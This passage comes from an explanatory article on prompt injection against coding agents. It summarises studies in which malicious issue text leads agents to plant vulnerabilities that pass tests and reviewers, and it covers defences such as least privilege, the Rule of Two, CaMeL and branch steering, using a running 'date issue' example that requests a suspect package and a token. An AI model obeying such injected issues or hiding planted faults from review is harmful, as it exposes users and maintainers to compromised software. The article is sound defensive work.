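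Peng and colleagues tried only one defence, a sentence telling the agent to avoid risky code and keep things secure and private. In a smaller comparison on information exposure, it lowered the attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3% for Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% for Qwen3-Coder. Without an attack, the rates were 0.8% and 9.5%.

They also tested whether the attack shows in the agent's actions. They recorded an agent's steps on the clean issue, replayed those steps with the altered issue in the prompt, and let the model write only the final patch. The attack still succeeded in 47.5% of cases for Kimi K2 and 25.0% for Qwen3-Coder. The agent had opened the same files and run the same commands as on the clean issue, so a filter on its commands would have had nothing to block.

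### A replication that also tested the checks

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, ran a similar experiment with different attacks. They took 150 SWE-bench tasks and wrote five malicious versions of each issue, one for each type of planted fault. The faults included running an attacker's command, writing files wherever the attacker chooses, and protecting sensitive data with weak, outdated hashing. They ran one agent on all 750 issues with each of three models (GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R).

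On average, 51.7% of the attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the planted fault. Trad and colleagues also ran the patched programs and triggered the planted behaviour, which partly answers the objection to the FCV study. However, the planted code took its input from the settings of the machine it ran on, and an attacker who can change those settings may already have considerable access.

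Trad and colleagues kept an issue only after it had worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the success rate is for attacks that were tested in advance. A real attacker can also test an issue on another model before posting it.

The published figures also show that the tests did little to catch the planted fault. With GPT-5 mini, 63.5% of all patches for malicious issues passed, compared with 64% of those that contained the fault. The corresponding figures are 72.9% and 72% for MiniMax-M2.5, and 64.1% and 64% for DeepSeek-R. The tests rejected patches that failed to repair the bug, whether or not they contained the planted fault.

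Trad and colleagues then ran two static analysis programs, Bandit and Semgrep, on the patches that had passed, and had four models review them. Some reviewers received the patch and the scanners' findings, and others received the issue as well. The models' shares in the following table are estimates calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Check | Malicious patches flagged |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 10–13% |
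| Semgrep | 32–40% |
| Model with the patch and scanner findings, average | about 45% |
| Model with the issue as well, average | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the issue as well | about 70% |

Semgrep did best on planted code that used an openly dangerous operation, such as running a system command, and worse on code whose danger depended on context, such as code using a file path that the attacker controls.

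Trad and colleagues report an average accuracy of 65.9% for the models that also received the issue. A reviewer that rejected every patch would have scored about 80%, because about four in five patches in this test were malicious. The models flagged few of the legitimate patches, but those were plain bug fixes, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would reject a legitimate new feature or package.

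The reasons for the misses fit the problem of the circular standard. In a sample of 600 missed attacks, the reviewing model accepted the planted behaviour as part of an ordinary repair or feature in 359 cases. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of bad intent and found none.

Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence yet. Trad and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 malicious issues that had worked on all three earlier models, and 85.4% succeeded again. These were the most effective attacks in the collection, so the figure isn't a general failure rate for Opus 4.5, but it shows that an attack that works on several models often works on a stronger one too.

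### Reviewers that share the agent's weaknesses

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that a reviewer running on the same model as the agent can share its blind spots. If the model added extra logging because it treats logging as harmless, it will probably do the same when it reviews the patch.

Harmful patches have also got past review tools that real projects use. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) obtained approval for 32 of 33 changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. Hiding the patch author's description from the reviewer restored detection in the affected cases, although some also required removing the commit message and code comments.

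This seems to conflict with Trad and colleagues' finding that reviewers caught more malicious patches when they received the issue. The results probably differ because Trad and colleagues attached each planted fault to an unrelated bug, so a reviewer with the issue could notice that the repair didn't need the faulty code, while Alexopoulos and colleagues studied descriptions written to justify the harmful change itself. A project could get both benefits by having one reviewer judge the code without any explanation and another compare it with the issue, but this would require a second review and produce more false alarms.

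### Standards that the attacker did not write

A reviewer needs to check the patch against a standard that doesn't come from the issue, because the issue may contain the injection. The standard can be the project's own policy, a list of properties that must always hold, or a maintainer's statement of the task.

A policy takes the least work of these checks. The date library's maintainers could decide that no automatic merge may add a package, change a workflow or alter the release process. A short program can enforce this by checking which files the patch changes, regardless of the reason given in the issue. The line that adds `tzshort` would block the automatic merge, and a person would have to review the patch. Every legitimate new package would also need review, and the policy doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to approve it.

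A security invariant is a property that the software must keep through every change. The date parser, for example, should never contact another machine or start another program. The maintainers can test this by running the parser in an environment that records such attempts. The test will catch `tzshort` if it sends data out as soon as it loads, but will probably miss it if it waits for a certain date. Kings_Herald's owner could require that no command gives one named player an advantage, but only if the owner thinks of this before somebody requests such a command.

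Some developers go further and prove mathematically that a program has the required properties. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for such proofs, and an automated prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Much of the work is stating the conditions and writing code that suits the prover. Python projects rarely have anything comparable.

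One of the agents swapped two fields in the code that creates a program's encryption keys. The proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an established program that follows the same public standard. A proof covers only the properties that have been specified, and testing against an independent implementation can reveal a missing one.

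*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) likewise warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. Its system therefore protects the specifications and trusts no agent by default, but the paper still treats their integrity as the weaker point. If an agent derived the conditions for a proof from a stranger's issue, the proof would be as circular as the test for the million points.

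The third standard is the maintainer's own description of the job. For the date issue, it could read: "Recognise the abbreviations in our documentation and raise an error for any other. Change only the parser and its tests." A human or model reviewer would compare the patch with this description. The new package would be an unexplained addition, even if the stranger gave good reasons for it.

This takes the maintainer a few minutes per issue and requires some understanding of the bug, which the project may have hoped to leave to the agent. If the parser can't be fixed without a new package, the reviewer will also reject a correct patch until the maintainer changes the description.

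### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to rule out reliable automatic checks. He proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, unless all programs have that property or none do. So a tool meant to determine, for any program, whether it can return a secret must sometimes be wrong or fail to reach an answer.

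The theorem is about all possible programs, so it doesn't rule out a tool that gives the right answer for every patch the date library will ever receive. Nor does it rule out a tool whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless patches. For example, a checker could reject every patch to the parser that contains any means of contacting another machine, even in a line that never runs. In Python, it would also have to reject code that builds its instructions while running, since it couldn't tell what those instructions would be.

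Even a perfect checker would not solve the harder part of the problem, which is deciding what to check for. Rice's theorem is about properties that have already been defined, and nobody can tell by analysing the code whether Kings_Herald's owner wants the reward.

### How well people find planted faults

A maintainer knows what the project wants, which no scanner does. But a human reviewer also has to notice the relevant line.

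In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change with two planted vulnerabilities. One revealed sensitive information through an error message, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told that the review was about security. Two further groups also received a security checklist.

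| Instructions | People | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |

The checklists brought no further improvement, even when Braz and colleagues tailored them to the change. Some participants who missed a fault said they had focused on the code's structure and readability. Others didn't know that the password method was unsafe.

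These two faults resemble those that agents most readily plant. Information exposure was by far the most successful type in the FCV study, and weak hashing had the highest single success rate in Trad and colleagues' tests, at 64.0%. Requests that look harmless to a model may therefore also look harmless to a reviewer who isn't thinking about security.

The participants were volunteers in an online experiment, and a maintainer who has to work with the code afterwards may be more careful. But the participants also weren't given a persuasive reason for the faulty lines, which an attacker would provide.

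Reviewers also miss faults that take little judgement to spot. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied 4,022 pull requests from coding agents that changed sensitive files, such as workflow settings and scripts. They found 74 genuine passwords and keys there, and no automated tool or person had raised a warning about 60 of them. A key has a recognisable form, which should make it much easier to find than a malicious feature. Human collaborators had added about two-thirds of the 74, so the result is stronger evidence of weak review than of careless agents.

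Sakib and colleagues used two models to search for signs of poor security and found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests. Most concerned the supply chain, such as an instruction to install a package without pinning its version. These signs indicate a risk but don't prove a vulnerability. Pinning the version would prevent a later, harmful release of `tzshort` from being installed automatically, but the maintainers would then have to inspect and approve every update.

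### Whether anyone has time to review

Agents produce patches faster than projects gain reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

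The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote less. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and around half received an approval without any comment.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, which users notice and report, but it is much weaker evidence about planted faults, which attackers design to cause no visible trouble. The study also covered only the company's own developers, with no outsiders, so it measures review capacity rather than resistance to attack.

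As a rough illustration, suppose a project reviews 68% of its patches by hand and its reviewers perform like those in the 2022 experiment. If they aren't told to look for security problems, human review would catch about 2% of patches with the exposed information and 14% of those with weak password protection. If they are told, it would catch about 31% and 41%. Giving this instruction takes almost no effort and would help more than reviewing every patch without it.

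Public projects face a similar shortage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research which found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In a survey of developers, *Level Up!* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more pull requests.

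A project with little time can have people review only the changes that its policy singles out. In the date library's patch, that would be the one line that adds `tzshort`.

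## Limiting what an injected agent can do

Filters, trained models and reviewers all miss some attacks, so a maintainer also has to plan for an agent that obeys the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments in which attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

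The damage a hijacked agent can cause depends on what it can do. An agent that can only choose a label for an issue can at worst mislabel it, but one that can publish software puts everyone who installs that software at risk.

### Why a second filter helps less than expected

A maintainer may want to try adding another filter before restricting the agent. How much this helps depends on how often the two filters miss the same attacks. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. In between, the pair misses 1% + 9% × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the filters' errors, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

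The filters' errors overlap because some attacks are hard for every filter. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude requests for credentials, and each filter misses 2% of those. The other 10% are malicious specifications, and each filter misses 82% of them. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each kind of attack, two filters together miss 6.8% of attacks, and almost all of these are malicious specifications. The project would need twelve such filters to miss less than 1% of attacks. If each filter also wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate issues, independently of the others, the twelve together would block 46% of them.

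These rates are invented, but researchers have found the same problem in related systems. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. It points out that any two detectors' errors correlate because some cases are harder than others, whatever methods the detectors use. Buying the second filter from another company may not help much. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most of the cases that both got wrong.

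A stack of filters can still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to find one text that passes all of them. But an attacker who can test against the whole stack will search for such a text.

### Least privilege and isolated secrets

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the powers its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 principles for protecting computer systems.

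Agents in GitHub's agentic workflows can only read by default. Maintainers can set separate permissions for code, issues, pull requests and discussions, so a labelling agent can be allowed to read issues and nothing else. An agent can read other repositories only with a personal access token that covers them. Without that token, an agent could not have leaked a private README as the GitLost agent did, however the attacker worded the issue.

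Permissions are often broader than the task requires. A token that can add a label to an issue can usually close the issue too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there. An agent that can only send a label from a fixed list to a separate job has much less power than one that holds the token.

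Access to secrets also needs to be limited. GitHub explains that everything in an action runs in one trust domain by default, so a hijacked agent can reach authentication secrets and contact any machine. According to InfoQ (2026), it can also read environment variables and configuration files on a shared runner. GitHub's agentic workflows therefore load tokens only into the containers (isolated compartments on the runner) that need them, and never into the agent's own container, according to ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow*.

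With this arrangement, part 5 of the date issue fails even if the agent obeys it, because the agent has no token to put in its reply. Translating the request or telling the agent to encode the answer doesn't help the attacker. But the agent must have no way to get the secret, and in Guan's attack on Copilot it did have a way.

Isolation makes some legitimate repairs harder. An agent without credentials can't reproduce a fault that appears only after logging in to a paid service, so a maintainer has to run the test or supply a recording of the service's responses. Isolation doesn't hinder the date parser repair, which needs no credentials.

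Neither measure stops part 4. To add `tzshort`, the agent only has to edit the project's list of required packages, and any agent that repairs software must be able to edit files.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can tell such an agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, so if an agent needs private data to do its job, its developers can remove one of the other two instead.

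Willison's example is an attack on GitHub's MCP server. That single tool let an agent read a stranger's public issue, open private repositories and create a pull request containing what it found there. He doesn't think filters make this combination safe. Vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

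- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as communicating, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes a database without stealing any data.

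The date library could satisfy the rule in three ways. It could drop A by accepting issues only from members. Meta proposes something similar for an agent that works on a company's internal code, with a filter that checks who wrote each source. The library could drop B by running the agent without secrets or access to private systems, or drop C by holding the agent's work until a person has checked it. A public project that wants its agent to fix bugs reported by strangers has to give up B or C.

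Suppose the agent gives up B. It reads the date issue in an isolated environment, adds `tzshort` and opens a pull request. This complies with the rule, and the agent leaks nothing. But if a maintainer merges the patch, the stranger can influence the programs of everyone who uses the library, even though the agent's session had no sensitive access.

Meta's rule applies to single sessions, so a project must also track what passes between them. If an agent writes a file after reading a stranger's issue, the next agent should treat that file as untrusted too. OpenAI's duplicate-finding workflow lacked this protection.

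Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it could start with internet access and lose it permanently before opening internal systems. A coding agent could read public documentation, then test its fix on private customer data. But the issue would still be in the agent's context, and publishing the patch could make some of that data public. The project would have to keep the patch private until somebody checked it.

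Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A stricter approach aims to keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's choice of actions at all. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle, all of which restrict the tasks the agent can perform.

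Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. It uses a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which has no tools and is the only one that reads untrusted text. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can then have the program use `$VAR` in a later step without reading its contents.

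Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their ideas to a software-engineering agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes code. They compare three designs.

| Design | Protection | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before sensitive actions | An attacker can hide the harm in the code | Constant questions defeat much of the purpose of the agent |
| Use only trusted documentation and code | Depends on which sources and tools the project allows | The agent becomes much less useful |
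| Have a quarantined model turn outside material into a strict description of its functions | An instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion | The agent loses explanations and examples |

Attackers can get around the first design without having the agent install anything. The agent can add a line that imports a malicious package, and the user may then download the package when the program fails to run. In the date issue, a maintainer who refused to let the agent install `tzshort` might later install it to get the tests working.

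The third design could, for instance, limit function names to 30 characters. If the documentation of `tzshort` contained an injection, the coding agent would receive only something like `offset(abbreviation)`. It would also receive no information about the package's installation script, so the design wouldn't help it judge whether the package is safe.

In this case study, the task comes from the user and the untrusted text is documentation or code that the agent consults while working, whereas in the date issue the task comes from the stranger. A project could have a quarantined model turn the issue into a short form with fields for the function, the input, the wrong result and the expected one. Parts 1 and 2 would fit. The form would need another field for the error on unknown abbreviations, and it would have no room for `tzshort` unless the maintainers added a field for packages. They would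 then again have to decide which packages to accept. The form would work worst for feature requests, since their authors usually need ordinary sentences to explain what they want.

### CaMeL on the date issue

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, extends the dual-LLM pattern by having the privileged model write a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

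1. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and returns a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
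5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a maintainer asks CaMeL to give the date issue, number 412, one of the project's five labels. The privileged model could write this plan without reading the issue:

```
issue = read_issue(412)
label = ask_quarantined("Which of our five labels fits?", issue)
add_label(412, label)
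```

Only the quarantined model reads part 5, and it has no token. The plan has no step that posts a comment. The attacker may be able to change the value of `label`, but can't add a fourth line to the plan.

The tags protect private data that a plan handles. If a plan tried to post part of a private file under a public issue, the policy could deny the call because the public isn't among the file's permitted readers. An ordinary sandbox can't check whether a recipient is allowed to read the data. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an injected agent in a sandbox that permits email can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

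Now suppose the maintainer writes only "fix this issue". The privileged model doesn't know that the fault is in the date parser, which behaviour the author wants or whether the repair needs a package. If it reads the issue to find out, the attacker's text can influence the plan and the protection is gone. If it doesn't, it can only write a plan that leaves the repair to the quarantined model:

```
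issue = read_issue(412)
code = read_repository()
patch = ask_quarantined("Write a patch for this issue", issue, code)
propose_patch(patch)
```

The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't run the command in part 2 or test its own patch. The policy for the last line is also a problem, because the patch depends on a stranger's text and the interpreter therefore tags it as untrusted. A policy that denies untrusted patches blocks every repair, and one that allows them lets `tzshort` through.

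A more elaborate plan could run the tests, return any errors to the quarantined model and repeat this up to ten times. That would make the repair more likely to work, but it means running code that the quarantined model wrote under the stranger's influence. The plan stays the same, but the attacker may control a whole program that runs in one of its steps. The project would still need an isolated environment without secrets, as it would for an ordinary coding agent.

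Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) state in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that no design that separates planning from reading can solve tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. They also show that a planner can write long, branching plans when the work follows familiar routines. Their plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could react freely. Repairing software also has routines, such as finding the file, editing it and running the tests, so a planner might manage simple bugs this way.

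An attacker can also supply false information that makes the program take a harmful branch already in the plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A general repair plan might include "if the fix needs a new package, add it". Whoever wrote part 4 then only has to get the quarantined model to classify this fix as needing one.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a less rigid arrangement. A sub-agent can keep using tools after it reads untrusted text, but rules about where information may flow then restrict those tools. A sub-agent working on the date issue could edit files and run tests but not publish anything or open private data. This suits software repair better than a quarantined model without tools, though somebody still has to decide whether to accept the patch.

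### How these designs perform in tests

CaMeL does well on AgentDojo, where most tasks let the agent plan every step in advance. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and let through none of the attacks it is meant to stop. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Li and colleagues found the opposite on AgentDyn, where the agent must change its plan in every task. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o.

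| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call and updates them during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan at the start and checks proposed changes to it | 30.0% | 0.8% |

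CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in this comparison. Its perfect security score therefore means little, since an agent that did nothing would score the same. DRIFT did best but still reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results describe unattended work. These systems might complete more tasks if a maintainer answered their questions.

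Narisetty and colleagues call such systems out-of-band defences because software outside the model decides which actions to permit. They warn that researchers have mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of attacks, the same method that made many filters look strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

To begin filling this gap, they tested Progent against an attack adapted to it. Progent uses a language model to update its rules, so they disguised the harmful action as a routine step that had already been authorised. They ran a small open model on part of AgentDojo three times. Standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adapted attack succeeded against Progent in 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under standard attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

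This is encouraging but limited evidence for enforcing rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds agent security tools, and their study used one handwritten attack and has not been peer-reviewed. They suspect that the disguise also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They did not test attacks that use only actions the agent is allowed to take, such as the request for `tzshort` if the agent may edit the list of packages.

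Even if the rules hold, some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues call this the "deepest open problem" for these defences, and say there is no principled account of which such tasks can be made secure. Their example is an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the sender requests one. In that case, the user names the action and the email supplies the details. A coding agent told to "fix this issue" takes much more from whoever wrote the issue, including what the new code should do.

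CaMeL and some similar systems handle these cases by asking the user to approve the action. This brings back approval fatigue, and the attacker can try to mislead the person as well as the model.

### Three jobs with different powers

A project can divide the work of getting from a new issue to a published release into separate jobs and decide how much a stranger's text may affect in each. No single agent then needs every power the whole process requires.

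| Job | Powers needed | Worst outcome after injection | Filters that still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an issue | Read the issue and return one label, which another job applies | A wrong label, which may hide an urgent bug or start another workflow | A fixed list of labels, with a block on any that start other workflows |
| Draft a patch in a sandbox without secrets | Read the issue and public code, edit a copy, run tests and return a patch | A malicious patch that somebody later merges, or wasted computing time | Removal of hidden text, a rule against unreviewed packages, and patch review against the maintainer's own description |
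| Publish a release | Build the software and use the publishing credential | Malicious software on users' machines | Author checks on who can start the job, and checks that the code is the version the maintainers approved |

If the agent can only label issues, the project can let it read issues from anyone, because an injection can only change the label. The maintainers should still check the labels from time to time, since an attacker could get a real security report marked as a duplicate.

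The sandbox for drafting patches needs more care because the agent runs code there. It should be a machine that the project deletes after use, with no credentials, no access to private systems and few permitted network destinations. If the agent installs `tzshort` and the package searches for passwords, it finds none. With open network access, the package could still use the machine to attack others.

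The publishing job needs neither the issue nor a language model, because a fixed script can build the approved version of the code and upload it. If the maintainers want an agent to write the release notes, the agent can run in a separate job without the publishing credential, and a person can check the text before adding it.

The jobs also must not share anything that lets one job change what another runs. At Cline, giving the publishing job its own cache would have blocked the attack path from an issue title to a release.

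With this separation, the first two jobs hold no token that part 5 of the date issue could be used to steal, and part 5 never reaches the third job. Part 4 can still pass through all three jobs without any of them exceeding its powers. The triage agent correctly labels the issue as a bug, the coding agent returns a working patch that requires `tzshort`, and a maintainer merges it. The publishing job then builds exactly what the maintainer approved, and users install the package along with the new parser.
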